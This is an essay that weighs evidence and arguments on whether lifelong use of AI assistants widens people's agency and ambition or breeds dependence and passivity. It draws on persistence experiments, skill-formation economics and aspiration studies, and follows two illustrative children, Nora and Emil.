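# Does AI Widen Personal Agency Over a Lifetime, or Foster Dependence and Passivity?

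## What agency, ambition and dependence mean, and how they are measured

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks on request. People disagree about how years of such help will affect personal agency, meaning a person's ability to form their own goals and act effectively on them. Some expect that a tutor, adviser and helper available to everyone will sustain ambition from childhood to old age. Others expect the same help to leave people less able and less willing to do things for themselves. Still others think either can happen, depending on how the assistant helps. No study has yet followed people with AI from childhood into adulthood, so the argument rests on shorter and narrower evidence. Some of the disagreement also arises because people measure different things under the same name.

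Suppose two twelve-year-olds, Nora and Emil, each want to make a video game in which a fox jumps between rooftops, and both use the same AI assistant. Nora asks it for a first version, then asks why the fox keeps falling through the roofs. She changes the number that sets gravity, breaks the game and repairs it with more help. By spring she has started a two-player version that she would not have considered in the autumn. When the subscription ends, she keeps working on it, though slowly and with many complaints. Emil asks for the whole game and gets it. When something goes wrong, he pastes in the error message and receives a repaired copy. His game looks better than Nora's. After the subscription ends, he opens the project once, gets an error, closes it and does not go back.

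An account of how AI has affected these children has to distinguish four things: what each can do with AI, what each can do without it (which researchers call unaided performance), what each tries to do, and how able each feels. With the assistant, Emil does as well as Nora or better. Without it, he can do much less. Nora's projects have grown, while his have stopped. Yet in March, while the assistant was still running, both might have sincerely told a researcher that they were good at making games.

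The quantities can also diverge within one person. A shopkeeper who has never programmed and builds a booking system with an AI assistant can do more with AI than before and is attempting more. She still cannot program unaided, but it would be odd to call that a loss, since she never could. How far the change counts as a gain in agency depends on whether the booking system was her own idea and how often she will have to fix it alone.

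### Agency and the feeling of agency

Definitions of agency vary. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe seven capacities instead of choosing one definition. Each capacity comes in degrees: representing one's surroundings and options, having goals, attaching an expected value to the available actions, choosing among them, planning and monitoring oneself over time, learning from the difference between what one expected and what happened, and doing all this more or less without outside control. The list is meant to cover machines and simple animals too, so even a robot vacuum cleaner has a little agency. The list is useful for people because help can raise one capacity and lower another. Emil kept his goal but handed over the planning. He probably handed over much of the learning too, because Chai and Railton treat action as a way of learning in which every attempt tests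 an expectation, and Emil had no expectations about his code that could turn out wrong.

No single test measures agency in this full sense, but researchers can readily collect data on perceived agency, which is how able people feel to shape their lives. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. They sorted the reported gains into five kinds: instrumental (getting tasks done), cognitive (thinking clearly), affective (handling emotions), relational (dealing with other people) and structural (finding a way through institutions and complex systems). Structural gains came up less often than the rest. One business owner felt that AI had taken her from fulfilling 60 percent of her potential to over 80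 percent. Her estimate is good evidence of how she feels, but no outside observer could check it. Beacock and colleagues warn that such feelings may not turn into material effects or lasting capacity. They also recruited only daily users, so the study left out people who had tried a chatbot and given up. Several members of the team work at Google, which makes chatbots.

Self-efficacy is a narrower concept, meaning a person's belief that they can do a given kind of task. Researchers measure it with questionnaires that have people rate their confidence, but that confidence may be wrong. In a survey reported in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, 52% of teenagers felt confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those confident teenagers failed to identify the AI-generated image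 they saw. One image is a weak test, but few surveys of confidence include any test. AI also makes questions such as "How sure are you that you could make a game?" ambiguous, because a child may answer with or without an AI assistant in mind.

Locus of control is how far a person believes outcomes depend on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on outside forces such as luck and powerful people (an external one). Researchers measure it with questionnaires too, typically by asking whether success comes from effort or circumstances. The questionnaires don't test whether the belief is accurate. A teenager with few opportunities in a poor town may give an external answer because it is true. It is also unclear how respondents should classify an AI assistant that does what they ask, since it is both an outside force and an extension of their own effort.

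### Ambition and persistence

Ambition here means the difficulty and scope of the goals a person sets and keeps pursuing. Economists usually call this "aspirations". A survey can ask young people what education or job they are aiming for, and records can show what people begin, such as publishing a game, starting a course or registering a company. These records are harder to exaggerate than survey answers, but they become harder to interpret when tools change. A game that would have taken a twelve-year-old months to make in 2020 may now take one typed request. If the number of games triples, children may be aiming higher, or the same modest aim may have become easier to achieve. A count of starts also leaves out who had the idea and whether anyone was still working on it a month later.

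Persistence is continuing to work at a hard task when one is free to stop. The cleanest way to measure it is to give people a hard task and let them quit. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using fraction problems with a "skip" button. In their first experiment, some participants worked through twelve problems with an AI assistant, then lost access to it without warning and had three more to do alone. Others did all fifteen without it. Pay did not depend on the score, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The study measured unaided performance by the share of the last three problems each person solved, and persistence by the share they skipped.

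Liu and colleagues regard the skip rate as independent of ability because anyone can type in a guess without penalty. That seems too strong, since a problem takes more effort for someone who is bad at fractions, which gives weaker participants more reason to skip it. Skipping may also be a sensible use of time when no money or grade is at stake. The measure also counts a careless guess as persistence, a flaw the team addressed in a later reading experiment by treating any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. And with three test problems, one person's skip rate can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. The measure works for comparing large groups over a few minutes, but it gives little information about an individual.

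Questionnaires cover longer periods. *Expected Future Subjective Social Status Moderates the Relations between Perceived Parental Expectation*, a study of adolescents in rural China, used five items from PISA, the international survey of fifteen-year-olds. Respondents rated how well each item described them on a five-point scale. One item is "I continue working on tasks until everything is perfect". A perfectionist and a patient worker would both agree with it, and so might a student who wants to make a good impression.

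Much of the literature treats persistence as part of "grit", which combines perseverance of effort with consistency of interest. Nora could have a lot of perseverance but little consistency, working for hours on a difficult bug and later dropping games for the violin. The Academy of Finland's *Students' grit predicts later school achievement and engagement* describes a study of adolescents in which consistency of interest predicted academic success only in combination with perseverance. *Economic inequality and academic perseverance* notes that researchers have not agreed on what grit is. Perseverance also varies from subject to subject, so a drop in persistence at fractions is weak evidence about persistence at anything else.

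### Offloading, deskilling and dependence

Cognitive offloading means using an outside aid, such as a shopping list, calculator or search engine, to reduce the mental work of a task. Researchers measure offloading to AI by reading chat logs or by asking people how they used the assistant, and Liu and colleagues did both. Of the 37 participants in their second experiment who reported not using the assistant, 83.8% had never sent it a message, so these self-reports were roughly accurate. Chat logs don't show what users do with the replies. Nora and Emil might send the same question about gravity, but only one of them might read the explanation.

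Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. To show it, researchers need to know what people could do before they used AI. If AI users score below non-users on an unaided test, they may have lost a skill, failed to gain one, or been weaker from the start. Emil could not program when he began, so he had no programming skill to lose. Liu and colleagues cite recent work on medical training that uses the term "never-skilling" for this kind of failure to gain a skill. Children are probably more at risk of never-skilling than of deskilling.

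Dependence is reliance on AI that leaves a person unable or unwilling to act when it is absent. Not all reliance does this. Someone who has worn spectacles since the age of seven cannot read a road sign without them, but the spectacles did not cause the poor sight, and a wearer who breaks a pair can still borrow or order another. An accountant who does every division on a calculator can still do one on paper, and would notice an answer ten times too large. Emil's reliance is different because it has led him to stop when the help is gone. An unaided test can detect whether he is unable to act, and a skip rate can detect whether he is unwilling. To attribute either to AI, a study also needs a comparison group that never had it. Dependence can occur without learned helplessness, which is the passivity that follows experience of events one could not control.

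How harmless a calculator is depends on who uses it. Liu and colleagues argue that children must master fractions and reading before they can get to algebra or critical reasoning, even if these basic skills may seem like jobs for a tool. By that argument, an aid that does an accountant no harm could set a ten-year-old back considerably. The effect also depends heavily on what the child does with the help. Nora in effect arranged her own scaffolding, the educators' word for help that fits what a learner cannot yet do and is reduced as the learner improves.

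### Why the early years matter

Children begin to form habits of effort long before school. *Importance of Maternal Persistence in Young Children's Persistence* reviews findings that strong persistence develops between 6 and 14 months, that adults' efforts encourage 15-month-olds to keep trying for a goal, and that how much caregivers praise effort predicts persistence at 18 months. According to the OECD, the intergovernmental organisation that runs PISA, self-regulation in early childhood, the ability to manage one's reactions and impulses, is associated with better education, health and employment later in life. Children's beliefs about their own ability also begin to form early, largely through trying things and finding out what they can do.

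The most direct evidence on persistence comes from Sweden, where Håkan Andersson and Lars Bergman (2011) studied how task persistence in early adolescence relates to attainment in midlife. The work is also part of Andersson's 2012 thesis, *Childhood Self-Regulation, Academic Achievement, and Occupational Attainment*. More persistent pupils improved their grades more between the ages of 13 and 16. Persistence also predicted later educational and occupational attainment, though only among men. Differences in intelligence, motivation and social background did not explain the results. *Student characteristics and behaviors at age 12 predict occupational success* (2015) covers a longer span, comparing traits that researchers recorded in twelve-year-olds in 1968, including impatience, inattentiveness and responsibility as a student, with their careers at 52. Some of these traits predicted success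 even after accounting for childhood IQ and the parents' social position.

These findings make it reasonable to worry about anything that lowers persistence at twelve or thirteen, but both studies were observational, so the differences in persistence may partly reflect something else, such as a calm home or a good teacher. The children also grew up decades before chatbots, and nobody has shown that a tool that makes a teenager skip more problems in one afternoon makes them less persistent in the long run. The result found only in men also calls for caution, because it may reflect the jobs then open to women as much as the effects of persistence.

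### How many people use AI, and for what

By 2026, AI use had reached the ages these studies describe. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026), from the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, covers 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) covers American teenagers surveyed in autumn 2025. Adult figures come from Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) for the United States, Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) for Britain, and Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) for the European Union, with data from 2025. The surveys define use differently, so comparisons in the table are safer within one source than between sources.

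| Age | Place | Share | What counts as use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | US | 36% | has ever used a chatbot or companion | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 11 | US | 55% | same | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 13 | US | 73% | same | Youth AI Safety Institute |
| 8–17 | UK | 56% | uses AI | Ofcom |
| 13–17 | US | 64% | uses chatbots | McClain and colleagues |
| 16–24 | UK | 79% | uses AI tools | Ofcom |
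| 16–24 | EU | 64% | used generative AI in the past three months | Eurostat |
| 18–29 | US | 66% | ever uses chatbots | Pew Research Center |
| 30–49 | US | 61% | same | Pew Research Center |
| 50–64 | US | 42% | same | Pew Research Center |
| 65 and over | US | 23% | same | Pew Research Center |
| 65–74 | EU | 7% | used generative AI in the past three months | Eurostat |

Among all adults, the shares were 49% in the United States, 54% in Britain and, for ages 16 to 74, 33% in the EU. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though the wording of the question changed in the last year. Regular use is less common. About a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily, while 47% of American teenagers and 26% of American children aged 9 to 12 use one at least weekly. Among employed people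 in the euro area, 44% use AI every week and about 18% every day, according to a European Central Bank survey reported in Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

Adults mostly use chatbots to look things up and to do their work. Among Americans under 30, 54% use them to search for information, 41% of those with jobs use them at work, and 20% use them for emotional support or advice. Of Europeans aged 16 to 24 who use generative AI, 62% use it for school or university. American teenagers use chatbots for similar purposes. 57% have used them to find information, 54% for help with schoolwork, 47% for fun and 12% for emotional support.

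McClain and colleagues found that 10% of teenagers do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% do some of it that way, 23% a little and 45% none. "Help" in that question covers both Nora's way of working and Emil's. Young people's attachment to AI looks weak so far. In the Common Sense Media survey, 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without, and only 11% of teenage AI users enjoyed AI "a lot". Neither figure measures whether they could do the homework without it.

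## The case that AI could widen agency from childhood to old age

Marc Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) makes one of the most sweeping optimistic cases. Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicts that every child will have an AI tutor throughout childhood, and every adult an assistant that is also a coach, mentor, adviser and therapist. He cites research showing that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and work, stay healthier and succeed more often in business. Because AI gives everyone more intelligence to draw on, he expects everyone's results to improve. That inference has a gap, because an intelligent person notices without prompting that a contract looks odd, while someone with an intelligent assistant must first think to ask about it. Andreessen also has money at stake, since his firm is involved in several AI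 ventures, as Prakash noted in *Marc Andreessen predicts that children will have their own A.I.-powered tutors* (2023).

Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato argue in *Superagency* (2025) that people also benefit from one another's use of AI. They use "superagency" to mean the widespread empowerment that follows when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at once. A patient gains if AI makes her doctor better, even if she never uses a chatbot herself. In the book's introduction, also published as *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, they recall that critics once expected the printing press, the telephone and the car to damage society. They argue that books gave people more agency even though Socrates objected to writing, partly because a text cannot answer a reader's questions. They want billions of people to experiment with AI in ways they choose themselves.

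These examples show that such fears can be wrong, but they don't show that the fears about AI are. AI can answer questions, which Socrates complained that writing could not do. That helps a reader who is stuck, but it also lets other readers skip the reading. Hoffman discloses that he sits on Microsoft's board, led the first investment in OpenAI's for-profit arm, co-founded the chatbot company Inflection AI and invests in other AI companies. He answers the suspicion of bias by saying that he invests because he believes in the technology. That may well be true, but he would still profit if readers agreed with him.

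OpenAI, which earns money from ChatGPT, emphasizes access. Its *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people get from it. The company wants to close the gap with free access and products that help people do more than they thought they could, such as finding a job or developing a business idea. It reports that a typical power user consumes seven times as much computing power as a typical user, and links this to more valuable work. But computing power measures how much the machine does, so Emil's repeated requests for a repaired copy of his game would also count towards it.

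Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, made a more personal argument in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026. In the text he published as *Import AI 458*, he contrasts exploring the future, by asking what one wants to do with AI as it improves, with retreating from the present by dismissing AI. In his view, retreating is the passive choice because people who do it end up reacting to changes that others have made.

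Fidji Simo comes closest to a direct claim about childhood ambition in *AI as the greatest source of empowerment for all* (2025), written shortly before she joined OpenAI as CEO of Applications. Simo argues that AI lets people turn ideas into income whatever their age, credentials or location. She gives the example of her nine-year-old daughter, who decided to plan children's birthday parties. In one weekend, the girl used AI tools to build a working website without her parents' help, showed it to her friends and began taking on "clients". The example illustrates how AI can help a child start a project, but it covers only a weekend, so it can't show that AI sustains ambition. As the daughter of a technology executive, she also probably had plenty of money, contacts and encouragement.

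### The lifetime hypothesis

Put together, these writers' claims support an argument about a whole life, although none of them sets it out in this form:

1. Many people lower their goals because they lack skill, money, contacts or encouragement.
2. AI makes all four cheaper.
3. Success at a larger goal leads people to set larger goals later.
4. The gain therefore compounds, and a child who starts early gets the most from it.

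Suppose that Nora, who learned to repair her fox game, keeps an assistant all her life and that everything goes as the optimists hope. At twelve, she has nobody at home who can program, and her school has no computing club. The assistant gives her the explanations that a private tutor would have charged for. She finishes the two-player version, which leads her to start a game for strangers to play.

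At 22, Nora applies for her first job with several published games and no computing degree. Her chances may be better than they once would have been. Clark reports that Anthropic now hires people early in their careers who grew up with language models, and that it can more easily take on people from other disciplines because they can use Claude for the technical work. But he also expects some of the company's teams to hire fewer people, and Simo expects the same of companies in general. Nora may therefore be able to do far more than an earlier applicant could and still find fewer jobs to apply for.

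At 45 she wants to leave the games industry and sell exercise software to physiotherapists. Simo says starting a small business in the United States costs around $30,000 on average, and cites a report by Shopify, which sells software to online shops, in which people running businesses alone launched them 70% faster if they used AI. Some of that difference may exist because people who adopt new tools early would have launched faster anyway. In *What is the best age to confront AI?* (Cowen, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen guesses that 40-year-olds in well-paid but fairly routine work will do worst in relative terms, because they are too young to retire easily and rather old to retrain. Optimists answer that retraining will get easier. Clark predicts that by April 2028 he will have learned an entirely new skill from an AI tutor.

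At 78, Nora may not want to start anything. The assistant explains her blood tests, questions a medical bill and arranges the errands she can no longer run. Agency for her now largely means still deciding where she lives and which treatments she accepts. When Simo had a poorly understood chronic illness, she hired a tutor from Stanford to teach her biology and genetics, and she hopes AI will give other patients something similar. This part of the case doesn't rely on compounding, since someone who first uses an assistant at 75 could benefit nearly as much as someone who started earlier. The main obstacle is that relatively few people of that age use one.

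Nora has to supply the aims herself throughout. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), promise everyone a "personal AGI", an assistant with artificial general intelligence, or roughly a person's full range of intellectual abilities. They expect people's long-term role to include "deciding what is worth doing". If so, it matters a great deal where people get their ideas of what is worth doing.

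### What keeps people from aiming higher

Economists have good evidence that talented people aim lower than they could, but it points to a cause missing from the first premise. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patent and tax records to study 1.2 million inventors. Children whose parents were in the top 1% of incomes were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the bottom half. Differences in ability explained only part of this. In New York City, maths scores at about age eight accounted for less than a third of the gap between richer and poorer children. If women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have about four times as many inventors. Bell and colleagues call the missing inventors "lost Einsteins".

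The children's surroundings influenced even what they later invented. Among Boston residents, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, while those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to patent medical devices. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular technology if they grew up near women who did so, but nearby male inventors had no such effect on them.

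A general lack of money or schooling would not produce such a specific pattern. Exposure seems to matter. A child who knows someone who designs heart valves knows that people do this for a living. The study measured patents, so the lowered ambitions are an inference. Families also do not choose at random where to live, although comparing children who moved at different ages helps with that problem. If exposure is the cause, easy access to answers will do little for a child who has never heard of the subject she might ask about. A tutor could raise the subject, but it would need to suggest possibilities as well as respond to requests, and the child would have to take the suggestion seriously.

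Lori Beaman, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2012) came closer to a true experiment in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*. After a 1993 law, India reserved the leadership of village councils for women in randomly selected villages. The team used 8,453 surveys of adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents, from 495 villages in West Bengal. Parents and adolescents had higher hopes for boys than for girls. In villages where the post had been reserved for women for two election cycles, that gap was 25% smaller among parents and 32% smaller among adolescents than in villages where it had never been reserved. The gap in educational attainment had disappeared, and girls spent less time on household chores. Young women's job prospects had not changed, so the team attributed the effect mainly to the leaders' example.

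This is stronger evidence than the American study that a role model can raise ambition, because the villages with women leaders were chosen at random. It also suggests why an AI assistant might not have the same effect. A woman who runs the council grew up under much the same constraints as the girls who watch her, so her success is evidence of what they could achieve. An assistant can't offer that evidence by its own example because it has never faced those constraints. The woman leader also changed what parents hoped for their daughters, and parents have a large say in whether a daughter studies or does the washing. An assistant's encouragement on a girl's phone may never reach her parents.

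Role models can also influence people through film. Tanguy Bernard, Stefan Dercon and colleagues (2014), in *The Future in Mind*, invited randomly chosen people in rural Ethiopia to watch documentaries about people from similar communities who had succeeded in farming or small business. Six months later, the viewers' aspirations had risen, and more of their children were enrolled in school. Aspirations did not rise among people who had watched ordinary entertainment. An assistant that told a child about real people from places like hers might therefore do some good, although watching a short film about someone from a similar village is very different from reading a chatbot's paragraph.

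### Can AI supply encouragement?

Simo considers self-doubt, isolation and burnout the biggest barriers for many people, and hopes ChatGPT can give everyone the kind of coach who helped her own career. Alan Jacobs, a critic who annotated Andreessen's essay, finds this sort of hope awkward because Andreessen credits the AI tutor with infinite compassion but later insists that AI doesn't want anything. A child may not care about this difficulty, but may learn less from an infinitely patient tutor's praise than from that of a teacher who rarely gives it.

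Research on adults suggests that a chatbot can encourage people, at least for a while. *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped working adults set goals. Two weeks later, the chatbot had improved their progress. The explanation that held up was that they felt accountable to someone, a feeling that until now has usually required a human partner. Two weeks is too short to tell whether people will still feel accountable to a program once the novelty wears off.

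The result was less encouraging when AI wrote the goals itself. In *Optimized but Unowned* (2026), AI-written personal goals were better structured but less motivating, because people felt less ownership of them. The loss was greatest among people low in self-efficacy, whom readily available encouragement is supposed to help. They are probably also the most likely to accept a goal that someone else has written. Emil could be keener to make his game if an assistant asked what kind he liked than if it handed him a five-step plan.

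### Does success raise the next goal?

The third premise is plausible. Albert Bandura, the psychologist who introduced the idea of self-efficacy, thought that people gain it chiefly by succeeding at difficult things. Some of the daily chatbot users Beacock and colleagues interviewed seem to have had this kind of success. Most reported gains in more than one part of their lives, and one said all her different ideas were coming to fruition. But the study did not test whether they later set bigger goals.

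It also matters whom people credit for the success. If Nora thinks she fixed the gravity in her game, she has a reason to try something harder. Emil might reasonably conclude that the assistant is good at making games. He might still become more ambitious, since he now knows what he can get made. An optimist could say that this is enough, because people rarely judge an architect by what she can build with her own hands. That argument holds as long as Emil keeps his access to the assistant and can tell when the result is bad.

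Optimists focus mostly on what people can do with AI, while critics worry about how well they would manage on their own. The optimistic case is strongest for people like the shopkeeper who builds a booking system, who had no programming skills to lose and couldn't realistically have hired a programmer. The case is harder to make for children, because much of what they produce matters less than what they learn by producing it.

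### Ten years of newsletters

Clark's best example of AI widening his own agency comes from a hobby. For about ten years he has written Import AI, a newsletter for which he reads research papers, works to understand them, and summarizes each one and why it matters. For a recent essay, he gave an AI system the archive and asked it to find everything he had written about the use of AI in AI research, which it did well. He then had it follow the references, extract the data and draw graphs, and he saved the procedure as a "skill", a set of instructions the system can reuse. When he asked for 20 more graphs, it read a few hundred papers and produced them. Some relied on papers he had never seen, which he then read. He reckons that such work would once have taken him weeks and now takes minutes.

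Clark describes the newsletter as a kernel from which he could grow something much larger. He had made such graphs by hand and knew how many caveats the papers contain and which measurements are worthless. This experience helped him decide what to ask for and judge the results. He says the system could do this for him only because he had spent a decade on repetitive practice. The example therefore supports the second premise, with the qualification that AI let him do more with judgement he had acquired largely without it.

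The old graphs had also brought him contacts. Almost ten years ago he met academics who were planning the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI progress, and found that he had already drawn some of the charts they had in mind. He became a co-founder of the project. In his account, the charts served as proof of work, because people could see that he had spent a huge amount of time on the papers. If a teenager produces 20 excellent charts today, they don't show the same effort, because anyone might have made them in an afternoon. By making charts easy to produce, AI may have closed one of the ways an unknown enthusiast used to get noticed.

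It is unclear whether a child who starts with AI would acquire judgement like Clark's. He is now trying the same method in biology, where he doesn't have ten years of experience. He has the system generate graphs, picks those that interest him and reads the papers behind them. This puts him closer to a beginner's position and shows one way a beginner could learn, provided that she does the reading. But Clark already has a habit of distrusting graphs, which a twelve-year-old would still have to develop. She might do so by noticing the assistant's mistakes, though that will become harder as assistants improve, at least in the subjects children study.

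Clark's own advice to parents is cautious. In a conversation after the lecture, published by the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that co-hosted it, he said he hoped his children would take up some practice very seriously, "unencumbered by technology", perhaps reading, an instrument or a sport. He also wants people to read original sources and form an opinion before they discuss it with an AI system. He said he can judge Claude's personal advice only because he has already thought and written about his life elsewhere, and he worries about people who have no such practice. His interviewer brought up the "Claude Boys", a group of 13-year-olds who started, as a joke, to do whatever Claude told them and then did so in earnest. Clark called this clearly problematic, because everyone needs a part of life in which they make their own decisions and mistakes.

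The interviewer also asked whether Claude makes people better thinkers when they are not using it. Clark had no measurements, but he described a project in which Claude interviewed 80,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI. He thought that being made to reflect must have affected them somehow, though Anthropic had not measured this. In his earlier exchange with Cowen, he suggested that about ten might be the worst age to first encounter AI, because children that age will use it in ways completely unlike anything their schools do.

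Clark has also doubted that the gains will be even. In a January 2025 passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, he wrote that curiosity is neither evenly distributed nor generally nurtured. He expected the winners of the AI revolution to be people who had exercised a lot of curiosity with these systems, and he considered the resulting social disruption one of the greatest risks ahead. If success does compound, these differences will too. A slightly more curious child would try more things, succeed at more of them and aim higher the next year, while a classmate with the same AI subscription fell further behind.

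For the lifetime hypothesis to hold for most children, AI would have to make incurious children more curious, or at least be useful enough to draw them in. Access alone may not do that. *Scientists Gave 12-Year-Olds Access to an AI Tutor* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that researchers offered Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, to pupils at 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years, and the pupils largely ignored it.

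## The case that AI makes people dependent and passive

If success at twelve leads to bigger goals at thirteen, giving up at twelve may lead to smaller ones, and the compounding that optimists expect could work against a child. Emil's story shows how this could happen. He did little of the work on his game, so he learned little from it. Working something out for himself starts to feel slow because the answers came so fast, and next time he asks sooner. After a year he is well behind where he would have been, and working alone is harder as well as more tedious. At fourteen he avoids the programming course because part of the exam is on paper. As an adult he attempts only what an assistant can do for him, and he doesn't miss the rest because he never found out what he could have done.

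A lifelong loss follows only if every step in this chain holds. Experiments lasting a few minutes give some support to the early steps. The later steps rest mostly on theory and on research about children who had no AI.

### Why quick answers might make people give up

Liu and colleagues, whose participants skipped more fraction problems after losing an AI assistant, suggest two explanations. One is that when an assistant routinely finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect the task to be quick, and working unaided feels as if it takes more effort by comparison. The team likens this to hedonic adaptation, the tendency to get used to a higher income or a bigger house and stop feeling better off. Suppose Emil once expected to spend half an hour fixing a bug. After months of instant repairs by an assistant, he expects it to take a minute, so ten minutes of searching feels like failure.

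This shift reinforces itself. Each time Emil hands over a bug, he comes closer to expecting a fix in a minute. The next bug then seems more tedious to fix alone, so he is more likely to hand it over too, which shifts his expectation further. This can happen without him losing any skill or ever deciding to stop debugging. Liu and colleagues fear that each step will feel harmless and that people will notice the total effect only when it is difficult to undo.

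The loop may also run in reverse, because if the comparison with hedonic adaptation is right, a month without the assistant could make slow work feel normal again. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone years.

Their other explanation is that people discover what they are capable of by struggling, and someone who asks for help at the first difficulty never learns whether another five minutes would have been enough. Without that experience, people judge their own abilities less accurately and have less to go on when deciding whether to continue. This explains poor self-assessment better than it explains giving up, since a person who doesn't know his limits might just as easily overrate himself and carry on too long. For the explanation to fit Emil, he would have to underrate himself, which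 he might do if he measures himself against an assistant that nearly always succeeds.

The two explanations predict problems for different people. An accountant who learned long division at school knows she can do it, but she may still find it unbearably slow. A ten-year-old could lack that knowledge and also find the work too slow. The experiments did not separate the two explanations, and Liu and colleagues offer both as possibilities. They expect students with fewer academic resources to be the most vulnerable. They also doubt that limits on AI use will help much while people are still tempted to hand work over.

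### Why a loss in childhood might grow

An economic theory of how children acquire skills explains why a small early loss might matter later. *The Technology of Skill Formation* (Cunha and Heckman, 2007) models childhood as a series of stages. A child's skills at the next stage depend on the parents' characteristics, the child's current skills, and the investment the child receives now, such as care and teaching. These skills include perseverance and self-control as well as reading or arithmetic.

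In this theory, existing skills carry over and help produce further skills, which Cunha and Heckman call self-productivity. Existing skills also make new investment more productive, which is called dynamic complementarity. For example, a child who reads well gets more out of a history lesson. Together these effects mean that "skills beget skills", and that bringing a disadvantaged child up to a given adult level costs much more if the help comes late.

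A pessimist can apply the same reasoning to a loss. A child who lets AI do her reading at eight gets less from every later lesson that requires reading. Losing persistence could do even more damage, because every subject requires some. But people may also be able to rebuild persistence at a later age. Cunha and Heckman cite evidence that IQ scores become stable by about age ten, while programmes for adolescents can still change noncognitive skills. The part of the brain that governs self-regulation stays malleable into the early twenties.

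Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*, tested the theory with data from a trial that enrolled more than 1,500 young children in one of the poorest areas of China. In about half of the 111 villages, trained visitors spent an hour a week showing caregivers how to teach their children. Children of the same age got the same lesson, but some had joined the program younger and so had already had many more lessons. That difference let the team check whether earlier lessons made later ones more effective. They looked at how many children passed the first task at each new level of difficulty.

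Earlier lessons did help children of low and normal ability. In *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* (2026), a summary by the same team, those who joined at 21 to 25 months learned more slowly than those who joined at 10 to 15 months. High-ability children had generally mastered the material at the beginning of each level, so earlier lessons could do little to speed up their learning. Starting early also allowed low-ability children to close part of the gap.

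If lost practice works like missing lessons, children who don't pick things up easily would lose the most from handing their work to AI. That comparison is very uncertain, because the children in China were toddlers receiving extra teaching, whereas the worry about AI is that older children will lose practice they would otherwise have had. Gains from early programmes also often seem to fade, and losses might fade in the same way once Emil had a reason to learn programming. Heckman and colleagues reply that some of the apparent fading comes from the tests, because new skills emerge at each stage and a test that puts them on the same scale as the old ones can miss the gains. This makes fading weaker evidence that children catch up, but it doesn't show that a loss caused by AI would last.

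### Homework without the work

Before AI, a child who needed to hand in an essay had to write it or persuade someone else to. Now the child can have AI write it, which *Course design in the age of AI* (2026), an economic model of teaching, calls "doing-without-learning". In *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood*, Wei and Zhou (2026) model what this could do over a whole school career.

The child in the model has knowledge, discipline and judgement, each of which can grow or shrink. Discipline includes patience and the willingness to struggle with difficulty, and more of it makes later effort easier. Judgement is the ability to detect errors and evaluate claims. In each period the child chooses how much work to do herself and how much to delegate. Her grade depends only on the finished product. She also gives too much weight to the present, so a good mark tomorrow can outweigh a large loss at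 eighteen.

Wei and Zhou then set a limit below which AI supports the child's own work and above which it replaces that work. The limit rises with her effort and with what they call governance, meaning supervision and rules at home and at school. One such rule is that she must attempt a problem before asking for help. Below the limit, AI adds to her knowledge, though not to her discipline or judgement. Above it, AI reduces all three. For discipline, the rule is roughly:

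discipline next period = discipline retained + gain from own effort − loss from delegation above the limit

Both the gain and the loss are larger at younger ages.

Wei and Zhou derive two long-run harms from these assumptions. The child loses discipline, which makes later effort harder, and she lacks knowledge that later lessons require. A little more delegation above the limit is therefore most harmful in early childhood. Under some further conditions, access to AI benefits children who get more than a certain level of supervision and harms those who get less, and that level rises as AI becomes more capable. If this is right, giving every child the same assistant could widen the differences between them.

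Wei and Zhou's model can't show that using AI to replace a child's work harms her, because they assume that it does. In their equations, a child who has AI complete a whole worksheet even ends up with less discipline than one who leaves it blank. The psychology experiments they cite show that people remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read, which is a reason to expect a smaller gain from delegated work, but not an additional loss. Wei and Zhou also call supportive use unambiguously beneficial in the model, but their proof compares it only with use that replaces the child's work, not with a childhood without AI. A full test won't be possible until around 2040, when children who started kindergarten just after chatbots became widely available will reach the labour market.

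Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, are less certain about who would fall behind. They review evidence and propose experiments, starting from a comparison with machines. A crane lets a weak person lift as much as a strong one, whereas a sword is more useful to the stronger fighter. Computers seem to have had both effects. Among people born in Britain between 1940 and 1984, the spread of computers was associated with a wider productivity gap between university graduates and people who had finished only high school. Among people with the same education, however, the gap between those with high and low cognitive ability narrowed.

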